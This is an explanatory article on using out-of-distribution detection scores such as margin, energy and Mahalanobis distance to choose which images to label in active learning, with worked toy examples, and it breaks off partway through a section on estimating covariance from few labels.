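# Out-of-distribution scores for choosing which images to label: energy, margin, gradient norm, Mahalanobis distance and gradient projection

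## Choosing which images to label

Active learning is a family of methods for training a classifier with fewer labels. Labels usually cost more to collect than images, because a person has to look at each image and name its class. A practitioner trains a classifier on a few labelled images and uses it to pick the images that people should label next. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a related field that aims to flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data, so that nobody relies on the predictions for them. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID).

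Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and active learning both reduce a trained network's response to an image to a single score, and some researchers now use OOD scores to choose which images to label. They reason that the images most worth labelling are those unlike the ones already labelled. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Active Learning in the Open World*, tried five such scores: energy, margin, gradient norm, Mahalanobis distance and gradient projection. Margin was an active-learning score long before it was listed as an OOD score. The five can rank the same images quite differently.

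### The labelling loop

In pool-based active learning, the dominant setting according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), every unlabelled image is available from the start. These images form the pool. Khosravani and Zilles (2026), in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning*, write the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. Train the classifier on the images labelled so far.
2. Compute a number for every image left in the pool. This is the acquisition score.
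3. Send the b images that rank highest to people for labelling, and move them from the pool to the labelled set.
4. Retrain on the enlarged set and go back to step 2, until the money for labels runs out.

The first batch has to be chosen before there is a classifier to score images with, and most experimenters draw it at random. *Cleaning the Pool* (2025) writes the total number of labels as b + A·b, for a random first batch of b images and A rounds of b images each. Xie and colleagues, however, want pools with undiscovered classes, so their first labels cover only three of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. They then label 50 images in each of 15 rounds. On the much larger ImageNet, they start with ten of the 1,000 classes and label 1,000 images a round.

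Labelling one image at a time would let each choice benefit from the previous one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give two reasons why this doesn't work for deep networks: a single extra image has no statistically significant effect on accuracy, and each round requires a full training run. Images are therefore chosen in batches, but a batch can be redundant because images with similar scores often look alike.

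"Retrain" also means different things in different experiments. Khosravani and Zilles train from scratch each round. Xie and colleagues restart each round from the same pretrained image model and fine-tune all of it on the labels gathered so far. *Cleaning the Pool* freezes the pretrained part and trains only the final layer. This difference matters for any score based on an image's position in the network's feature space, because that space doesn't change between rounds when the pretrained part is frozen.

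### Features, logits, loss and gradient

A classifier network has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. The final layer then turns h into one raw score per class, the logit. For class k, with its own list of weights w_k, the logit is the dot product

z_k = w_k · h

(many networks also add a constant for each class, which the formulas here leave out). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

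p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. The class with the largest probability is the predicted label.

Training usually measures a classifier's error with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives the true class y. The loss is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope.

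For the final layer the gradient has a simple form, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, put to use for labelling. The part that belongs to w_k is

(p_k − 1) h if k is the true class, and p_k h if it is not.

A training step therefore pulls the true class's weights towards h and pushes every other class's weights away from it, by amounts that depend on how wrong the probabilities were and how long h is. If the classifier already gives the true class a probability near one, the weights barely change. Ash and colleagues reason from this that a pool image is worth labelling if its label would produce a large gradient, and so a large change to the model. Because the gradient depends on a label that the image doesn't have yet, they use the predicted label instead.

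### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier can give two classes equal probability because the image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both, but more information, such as a dictionary entry, can settle only the second. More labels would not remove ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty), but they can remove unfamiliarity (epistemic uncertainty), which comes from a lack of similar labelled data.

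Distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones can save money on labelling. A blurred digit that could be a 4 or a 9 will still be ambiguous after somebody labels it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) recommends that active learning avoid inputs with high ambiguity and low unfamiliarity.

Softmax probabilities do not separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this with Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which they added digits with several plausible labels. They measured the softmax entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. The ambiguous digits had high entropy, as they should. Pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, could have any entropy, and networks trained on the same data could give different entropies for the same unfamiliar input. When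 they trained on larger and larger parts of Dirty-MNIST, the entropy stayed roughly the same while the density of training data around the images in feature space rose, as expected if more labels make images more familiar but no less ambiguous.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and on how the data are described. Two classes that overlap when the classifier has one feature may be separable when it has two, and a better description can then resolve what looked like ambiguity. In a loop that retrains the feature extractor every round, the description changes every round too. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two terms have too many meanings to be useful, and that one should start instead from the decision at hand and its loss.

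The objection most relevant to labelling comes from Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose the labels of common inputs are coin flips, while rare inputs all share one unknown label. If the training data hold only common inputs, a million more of them won't help a model label the rare ones, but one labelled rare input is enough. The uncertainty about rare inputs can therefore be removed, but only with the right data. Young also considers the case where rare inputs make up a share η of the data. A random sample is then almost no use until it holds around 1/η examples, which is about a thousand labels for a class that supplies one pool image in a thousand. This is the best argument for choosing images by score, although no score can find a kind of image that the pool does not contain.

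### New classes and changed appearance

An image can differ from the labelled data in its class or in its appearance. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a car's vision system trained to recognise cars by day. A bicycle would be a new class, while a car at night would be a known class that looks different. They define new-class shift (also called semantic shift) as a change in the properties that fix an image's class, and appearance shift (covariate shift) as a change in the properties that can vary without changing its class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets aside a third kind of shift, a change in how common each class is, on the ground that it mostly reflects how people assembled the data.

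The two shifts tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a score is responding to. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that a change in the classes also changes the images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors meant for new classes relied largely on changed appearance, and that their performance fell sharply when the test included images of known classes that merely looked different. A labelling loop that uses such a detector may spend its budget on odd-looking pictures of classes it already covers. Labelling these pictures can be worthwhile if the classifier has to work at night, but it is a poor choice if the aim is to find a new class, such as bicycles.

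In active learning, the set of out-of-distribution (OOD) images also changes between labelling rounds. Xie and colleagues count an image as OOD if its class has no labelled example yet, so a single label makes the whole class in-distribution in the next round, even though the classifier may still be bad at recognising it.

### From detection score to acquisition score

An out-of-distribution detector compares an image's score with a threshold to decide whether the image is unfamiliar. Choosing images to label requires only a ranking, so the simplest method is to sort the pool by detection score and label the b most unfamiliar images. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the selection as long as their order stays the same.

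Papers differ on whether a high score means that an image is unfamiliar or familiar. Xie and colleagues define their scores so that a higher value means an image is more likely to be OOD, while much of the detection literature does the opposite. *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues, 2024) uses both conventions. Its score is the distance from an image to the nearest labelled example of its predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest labelled example of any other class. The method selects the images with the highest ratios for labelling. For detection, it applies a decreasing function to the same ratio, so that a high score means the image is familiar.

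Sign errors are easy to make and hard to spot, because a score with its sign reversed still produces a batch. Xie and colleagues list margin as the gap between the two largest probabilities, which is large when the classifier is confident. This contradicts their own stated convention. Gradient norm is more confusing because two versions share the name. Wang and colleagues describe the detection version as assuming that familiar images have larger gradients, whereas Ash and colleagues take a large gradient as a sign of uncertainty. Each score below therefore comes with the direction that selects an image for labelling, whatever convention its inventors used.

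Ash and colleagues point out that labelling the b highest-scoring images can fill a batch with nearly identical ones. *One Loop, Two Gains* adds that uncertainty-based scores are sensitive to outliers and noisy labels. OOD scores can also select similar images: when Xie and colleagues trained on three classes of CIFAR-100, the highest-scoring images were concentrated in a few of the unknown classes. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that methods do not simply carry over between OOD detection and choosing images to label, because detection methods often depend on special training and labelling needs variety within the batch. A score that detects OOD images well can still be a poor way to choose images, and only a labelling experiment can show whether it is.

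### Two simple baselines

Random selection labels b images drawn from the pool with equal probability and does not use the classifier. Core-set, from Sener and Savarese, picks images so that every pool image is close to a labelled one in feature space.

Random choice is surprisingly hard to beat. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) cites several studies in which core-set selection did not consistently improve on it. Core-set selection minimises the largest distance from any pool image to its nearest labelled image. In Equilbey's experiments, a smaller value of this distance did not reliably mean that the loss on the labelled sample was closer to the loss on the pool. On two pools of handwritten digits, choosing images to make the average distance small instead gave higher accuracy than random choice.

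### Four test points

One small example, which can be worked by hand, illustrates all five scores. Each image has a two-dimensional feature vector h. There are three classes, with means (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. Each class has unit covariance, so its images scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The weights of each class equal its mean, so the logit of a class is the dot product of its mean with h.

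The pool holds four images. A is typical of class 1. B lies midway between classes 1 and 2. C has almost no features, and D lies far beyond class 1.

| Point | h | Logits (classes 1, 2, 3) | Probabilities (classes 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 |
| B | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, 1, −2 | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 |
| C | (0.1, 0) | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.403, 0.299, 0.299 |
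| D | (6, 0) | 12, −6, −6 | 0.99999997, 0.000000015, 0.000000015 |

For B the arithmetic runs as follows. The exponentials of the three logits are 2.718, 2.718 and 0.135, which add up to 5.572, and 2.718 / 5.572 = 0.488. (The figures 1.73 and 0.87 round √3 and half of √3, and the table uses the exact values, which is why B is a perfect tie. Where a score needs a predicted label for B, class 1 takes it.)

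If the three classes are equally common and follow these bell-shaped distributions, the probabilities in the table are exactly right. Up to a constant, the logarithm of class k's density at h is −|h − μ_k|²/2 = μ_k · h − |μ_k|²/2 − |h|²/2, where μ_k is the class mean. The last term doesn't depend on the class, and the middle term is the same for every class because all three means have length 2. Both cancel in the softmax, leaving only the dot product.

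So B is truly ambiguous. The two classes are equally likely there, and a thousand labels would still split evenly between them. D shows what is lost when the terms cancel. Its h is three times as long as A's, so its logits are three times as large, and the softmax gives class 1 an even higher probability than it does for A. Yet hardly any image of class 1, or of the other two classes, would fall there. The softmax only compares the classes with one another, so it does not measure how improbable the point is under all of them.

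C could be an ambiguous image or an image of something new. Its three probabilities in the table are all near a third, as they would be for an image that resembled all three classes. But Wang and colleagues plotted the features of trained networks and found that images from unseen classes and other datasets tend to have shorter feature vectors than familiar images. An image of something new could therefore well land near the origin, where C is, and have the same probabilities.

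## Margin and energy

Margin and energy need only the logits, which the classifier already computes for every pool image, so they add almost no computation to a labelling round. Margin is calculated from softmax probabilities, so it loses whatever the softmax loses, including how far an image lies from all the classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed energy to keep some of that information.

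### Margin, least confidence and entropy

Margin is the classifier's largest class probability minus its second largest. People label the images with the smallest margins. A small margin means that the classifier gives its top two classes almost equal probability, and a label helps decide between them. Xie and colleagues credit the score to a 2001 paper by Scheffer and co-authors.

Two close relatives use the same probabilities differently. Least confidence selects the image whose largest probability is smallest. Entropy selects the image with the largest value of

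−(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K),

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches ln K when all K classes are equally likely. With two classes the three scores always rank images identically, because the larger probability fixes the smaller one. With three classes each can select a different image:

| Image | Probabilities | Margin | Largest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
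| X | 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Y | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Z | 0.45, 0.29, 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.07 |

Margin selects X, least confidence selects Y and entropy selects Z. Margin ignores the third class altogether, while entropy counts every class, however unlikely.

Entropy and margin differ more as the number of classes grows. Suppose there are 100 classes. One image has a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and another has 0.5 for one class, with the rest spread evenly over the other 99. Least confidence gives both images the same score. Entropy is 0.69 for the first image and 2.99 for the second, so entropy sampling selects the second, even though it has a clear favourite class. Margin sampling selects the first, because its margin is 0 and the second's is 0.495.

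The test points A, B, C and D have margins of 0.99, 0, 0.10 and 1.00. Margin selects B, the point midway between two classes, while least confidence and entropy both select C, the point with almost no features. A label at B would not improve the classifier in this example, because its probabilities are already exactly right, but in practice a label near B can help a classifier whose boundary is in the wrong place.

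D comes last under all three scores, for a reason that applies beyond this example. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, so the probability of one class and the margin both tend to one. This holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in that region.

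Hein and colleagues note that pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. They also show that the defect depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, where each training image's influence fades with distance, the probabilities approach 1/K far from the training data, so margin would select D.

### Calibration

Margin, least confidence and entropy all rely on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 for some class belong to that class. Deep networks are usually not calibrated, and Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, argue that poor calibration leads uncertainty scores to select the wrong images.

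They demonstrated it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 50 rounds of ten labels each. In one run they multiplied each image's logits by a random factor before applying least confidence, which then selected uninformative images. The resulting classifier was less accurate and worse calibrated than one trained with their own method.

Suppose the network's logits for test point A are ten times too small and those for C are ten times too large. The network still predicts class 1 for both, but A's margin falls from 0.99 to 0.22 and C's rises from 0.10 to 0.86, so A is now labelled before C. B's margin stays at zero because scaling equal logits leaves them equal.

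Scaling every image's logits by the same factor does less harm. With two classes, it doesn't change how the margin ranks images, but with three it can. Logits of (1.2, 0, 0) give a margin of 0.44 and logits of (1, 0, −10) give 0.46, but tripling all the logits changes the margins to 0.92 and 0.91. A uniformly overconfident network can therefore select different images from a calibrated one, even when both predict the same labels.

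Bui and colleagues estimate the classifier's calibration error on each pool image by comparing predicted probabilities with true labels for the labelled images that received similar probabilities. They label the pool images with the largest estimated errors, and break ties by least confidence. In later rounds the errors become smaller and more even, so least confidence decides more of the choices.

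Bui and colleagues report modest gains. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, their method reached 81.9% accuracy after the last round, against 79.5% for margin, 79.6% for least confidence and 77.9% for random choice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 67.0%, about one point above margin and least confidence and level with the gradient-based method of Ash and colleagues. Calibration also improved, but the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was still high on CIFAR-10, at 0.26 against 0.28 for margin.

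The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out labels. Bui and colleagues had to set aside a fifth of the labelled images to fit it. This left the classifier fewer labels to train on, so accuracy was significantly lower, and calibration was also worse than with their method.

Better calibration would not make margin select D. The probabilities in the example are already perfectly calibrated, and D still has a margin of 1.00, because the softmax only compares classes with one another.

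### Energy as a measure of density

The energy of an image is

E(x) = −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

and the images with the highest energy go for labelling. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. When one class is far ahead, its logit dominates the sum and the energy is close to minus that logit. The energies of A, B, C and D are −4.0, −1.7, −1.1 and −12.0. Liu and colleagues reverse the sign when they use energy for detection, so that a high score means a familiar image.

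The name comes from energy-based models, which assign each input a single number, low for inputs like the training data and high for others. Any probability density over images can be written as exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the total that makes the density add up to one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, noticed that an ordinary classifier already contains such a model. Their argument has three steps:

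1. Treat exp(z_k)/Z as the joint density of image x and class k.
2. Add over the classes to get the density of the image alone, p(x) = (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))/Z. Dividing the joint density by p(x) gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the reading is consistent with the classifier.
3. Take logarithms: ln p(x) = −E(x) − ln Z.

Nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z for real images, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the classifier's joint density is right, the images with the highest energy are those in the sparsest parts of the data.

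Liu and colleagues use the same algebra to explain why the largest softmax probability is a worse detector. Its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit, and the two partly cancel because familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a largest probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Similarly, A and D have largest probabilities of 0.995 and almost exactly 1, but their energies are eight units apart. Here, however, D has the lower energy even though it is far from all the classes.

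In their experiments, energy detected unfamiliar images better than the largest probability did. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Averaged over six sets of OOD images, energy lowered FPR95 from 51% to 33% for the network trained on CIFAR-10, but only from 80% to 74% for the one trained on CIFAR-100. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image. For the CIFAR-10 network, energy raised average AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and lowered it for pictures of textures and house numbers.

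### The same probabilities with different energies

Training a classifier doesn't determine its energy, which weakens the density argument. If we add any function c(x) to all the logits of image x, every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by the same factor exp(c(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as an extra degree of freedom in the softmax. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on the probabilities, but the energy becomes E(x) − c(x).

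Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledged this freedom and used it to train the classifier with both the cross-entropy loss and a separate term that fits p(x) to the training images. The separate term requires drawing sample images from the model during training. Liu and colleagues applied the energy formula to classifiers trained on cross-entropy alone, which does not fit c(x) to the data.

The test points show the size of the error. Their three classes are equally common bell-shaped clouds, so the true log density is

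ln p(h) = −E(h) − |h|²/2 − 4.94,

where |h| is the length of h. The constant collects half the squared length of the class means (2), ln 3 and ln 2π.

| Point | Energy | Half the squared length of h | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 2.0 | −2.9 |
| B | −1.7 | 0.5 | −3.7 |
| C | −1.1 | 0.005 | −3.8 |
| D | −12.0 | 18.0 | −10.9 |

D is the most familiar of the four points by energy but the least familiar by density, about 3,000 times less likely than A. Energy and density give the same order for A, B and C because these points' feature vectors are short enough that the missing term doesn't change the ranking.

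Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the general case of Gaussian classes that share one covariance. They compare two sets of logits that give identical class probabilities. The first is linear in the features, like the logits in the example, and its energy does not follow the density. The second is minus half the squared distance from each class mean, scaled by the covariance (the Mahalanobis distance), and its energy equals minus the log density up to a constant. They propose this second energy as a score. Its FPR95 was 57% on CIFAR-100, against 74% for ordinary energy, but on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse, at 37% against 33%. The match with the density also depends on the assumption about the classes. In a toy mixture from *ConjNorm* (2024), where one class follows a skewed gamma distribution, the distance-based score no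 longer matches the density.

An ordinary change to a network's weights can change its energies. Adding the vector (−3, 0) to the weights of all three classes lowers every logit of an image by three times the first coordinate of h, which leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible image. The energies of A, B, C and D become 2.0, −0.2, −0.8 and 6.0, and the labelling order reverses from C, B, A, D to D, A, B, C.

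What settles the energy in practice is mostly the way people train networks. The final-layer gradients of all the classes add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one. So plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. If it reaches zero, the logits of every image also add up to zero, as they do for all four test points. In that case energy has a simple form:

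E(x) = (ln p_1 + … + ln p_K)/K.

This follows from summing z_k = ln p_k − E(x) over the classes. For C it gives (−0.91 − 1.21 − 1.21)/3 = −1.11, as before. Energy then depends only on the probabilities and gives no separate information about density. Unlike margin, it gives weight to the smallest probabilities. The energy of D is −12 because the classifier gives two of the classes a probability of 0.000000015 each.

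*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the energy of a linear final layer can become arbitrarily low far from the data, so exp(−E) has an infinite total over feature space and no Z can turn it into a density. For images with bounded pixel values the total is finite, but c(x) is still arbitrary.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, attribute actual detection errors to shifted logits. They work with networks that classify the nodes of a graph. An earlier method for these networks averages each node's energy with its neighbours', so one extreme value affects the scores of nearby nodes. They added two training terms to keep the length of the logit vector and the sum of the logits similar across nodes. On one benchmark graph with artificially altered links, FPR95 fell from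 73% to 26%. This is evidence that constraining the logits can greatly improve detection, though on graphs rather than image pools.

### Why energy can still be useful

Energy may detect unfamiliar images for reasons that have little to do with density. Liu and colleagues compared the energy of an ordinary classifier with that of Grathwohl and colleagues' model, whose energy had been fitted as a density. Both were trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier's energy had an AUROC of 0.91 for house numbers, 0.87 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.78 for pictures of faces, compared with 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75 for the fitted density. The networks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the result is hard to explain if energy works by approximating density.

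An accurate density is also not always a good detector. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, had an AUROC of 0.05 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers were the OOD images. This means it almost always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

A more likely explanation is that unfamiliar images have short feature vectors, as Wang and colleagues found, which puts the images near C, where energy is high, rather than near D. If so, energy should work when new classes produce short feature vectors and fail when they produce long ones in the direction of a known class.

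How well energy works also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three scores on three image networks. The largest softmax probability worked best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the largest logit on Swin Transformer. Another source of error, described in *TriScore* (2026), is that some classes receive larger logits than others on familiar images, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit over ID data before computing energy. Active learning may provide only a handful of labelled images per class for estimating those averages.

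Liu and colleagues obtained much better detection by training with an added loss term that lowers the energy for ID images and raises it for images from a large outside collection. FPR95 fell to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. This training requires images known to be outside the classes of interest.

In a labelling loop, people mark some of the chosen images as irrelevant, and Zong and Huang (2025) use these images in *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation*. They read high energy as a sign that an image lies in a sparse region and so is unfamiliar, but consider energy alone inadequate because it does not use the images already marked irrelevant. They train a second network with one extra class for those images. Its unfamiliarity score is the energy over the known classes minus the energy for the extra class.

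To measure ambiguity, Zong and Huang take the energy over all the classes and subtract the energy over all but the most likely one. The arbitrary c(x) cancels, and the difference equals ln(1 − p_max), where p_max is the largest probability. It therefore ranks images exactly as least confidence does.

### The formulas in *Deep Active Learning in the Open World*

In the table where Xie and colleagues define their scores, the energy formula contains probabilities in place of logits. As printed, the score is

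−ln(exp(p_1) + … + exp(p_K)).

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72, and the score varies little. With three classes it ranges from −1.55, when one class has all the probability, to −1.43, when all three are equally likely. The scores of A, B, C and D are −1.550, −1.454, −1.433 and −1.551. A and D, which were eight units apart, now differ by 0.002. With 100 classes the range is only −4.622 to −4.615. In 16-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers of this size are 0.004 apart, most images in a pool would have tied scores.

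The narrow range is harmless for the four points because their order stays the same, but the order can change for other images. Take one image with probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, and another with 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. If the logits sum to zero, their energies are −2.5 and −1.4, so energy selects the second image. The printed formula gives −1.458 and −1.467 and selects the first. For small p, exp(p) is close to 1 + p + p²/2, so the printed score mostly reflects the sum of the squared probabilities, which measures how concentrated they are and is related to entropy. The printed score depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding c(x) to the logits doesn't change it, but it also loses anything else that the softmax discards.

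The margin formula in the same table lacks the minus sign that the paper's convention needs, so as printed it would rank D and A first for labelling and B last. For both scores, the code used in the paper's experiment comparing OOD scores may differ from the printed formulas.

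## Mahalanobis distance

Margin and energy, which are both computed from the logits, would rank D last for labelling. The Mahalanobis distance is computed from the feature vector h instead. It measures how far an image lies from the nearest class mean, relative to how widely the labelled images scatter around their own class means. People label the pool images with the largest distances.

### The procedure

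Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the score for OOD detection. It needs no change to the trained classifier:

1. Average the feature vectors of each class's labelled images to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every labelled image's feature vector the mean of its class. Average the products (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all labelled images. The result is the covariance matrix Σ, a table showing how strongly each pair of features varies together. All classes share it.
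3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to every class mean, (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), and keep the smallest.

Lee and colleagues also compute the distance in earlier layers of the network and take a weighted sum across layers. Before measuring, they alter the image very slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, which separated in-distribution from OOD images better in their tests. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, FPR95 was 68% for the largest softmax probability and 45% for the distance in the final features. Using all layers lowered FPR95 to 9%, and altering the images as well lowered it to 4%.

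These additions depend on tuning. Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on a validation set that included OOD images. When they used deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images instead, FPR95 rose from 4% to 24%. When the goal of labelling is to find undiscovered classes, there are no examples of them to tune on. *Pareto Optimization for Active Learning under Out-of-Distribution Data Scenarios* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines the distance with entropy to avoid irrelevant images, and simply averages the distance over the layers.

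### The link to the softmax

The test example assumed unit covariance, but any shared covariance leads to the same kind of classifier. Suppose class c makes up a share π_c of the images and its feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ. Up to a constant, the logarithm of π_c times the density is

ln π_c − ½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Multiplying out the square gives

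μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + ln π_c − ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h.

As in the test example, the last term cancels in the softmax. This leaves the dot product of h with the weights Σ⁻¹ μ_c, plus a constant for each class, which is the form of the logits in an ordinary linear final layer. If each class had its own covariance, the last term would differ between classes and the logits would no longer be linear in h.

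The accuracy of a softmax classifier doesn't show that its features are Gaussian, because any factor common to all the class densities cancels in the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues checked the assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as accurate as the softmax. But this doesn't test how quickly the density falls off away from all the classes, which matters most for detecting unfamiliar images.

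### What the inverse covariance does

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. One image is 1 above its class mean in both features, and another is 1 above in the first and 1 below in the second. Both have a squared Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 10. The second distance is larger because the features usually rise and fall together, but in that image they deviate in opposite directions.

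Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write the distance as a sum over rotated axes along which the deviations are uncorrelated. Each term is the square of the image's displacement along one axis, divided by the variance along that axis. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which the features agree and 0.2 along the direction in which they disagree, so the distances are 2/1.8 and 2/0.2.

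Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions with little variance, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) emphasises. This weighting is useful if a feature hardly changes within a class, but harmful if its variance looks small only because there are few labelled images.

Unlike energy, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the final layer's weights, so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves it unchanged. Rescaling a feature also leaves the distance unchanged, because the covariance changes with the feature.

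### The four test points

With unit covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. In two dimensions, the share of a class's images that lie at least this far from the mean is exp(−d²/2).

| Point | Squared distance | Share of class 1 at least as far away |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% |
| B | 3.0 | 22% |
| C | 3.6 | 16% |
| D | 16 | 0.03% |

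The labelling order is D, C, B, A. Mahalanobis distance is the only one of the five scores that selects D. For class 1 the squared distance is |h|² − 2 μ_1 · h + |μ_1|², which for D is 36 − 24 + 4 = 16. The 36 is the squared length of h, which the softmax discards. B's ambiguity does not raise its score, because the score depends only on the distance to the nearest class, not on how close the next one is.

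### Estimating the covariance from few labels

Detection studies usually estimate Σ from tens of thousands of labelled images or more, while an active learner may have only a few hundred. Within each class, the deviations from the mean sum to zero, so a class with m labelled images gives at most m − 1 independent deviations. With n labelled images in K classes, the estimate of Σ therefore has rank at most n − K.

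Xie and colleagues had found 73.5 classes on average after 250 labels on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes are much rarer than others. With 74 classes, the rank of the estimated covariance Σ is at most 176, while the feature space has several hundred dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions, so Σ⁻¹ does not exist. Xie and colleagues do not say how they estimated or inverted the covariance.

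A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with zero variance. But a new class may differ from the labelled images only in those directions, and the distance would then fail to detect it.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, showed how much a poor covariance estimate can hurt detection. They worked with text rather than images, training a network with 768 features to sort chatbot requests by purpose, using five labelled examples for each of 12 classes. Estimating the covariance from those 60 examples gave an AUROC of 85%. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples raised the AUROC to 99%, so the features were good enough even though the network had still learned from only five examples per class. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

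Since a labelling loop can't wait for 30,000 labels, it needs a cheaper estimate:

- **Shrinkage** mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance and α lies between 0 and 1. Every direction then has some variance, so the inverse exists. The price is that α, rather than the data, sets the weight of the directions in which the labelled images don't vary.
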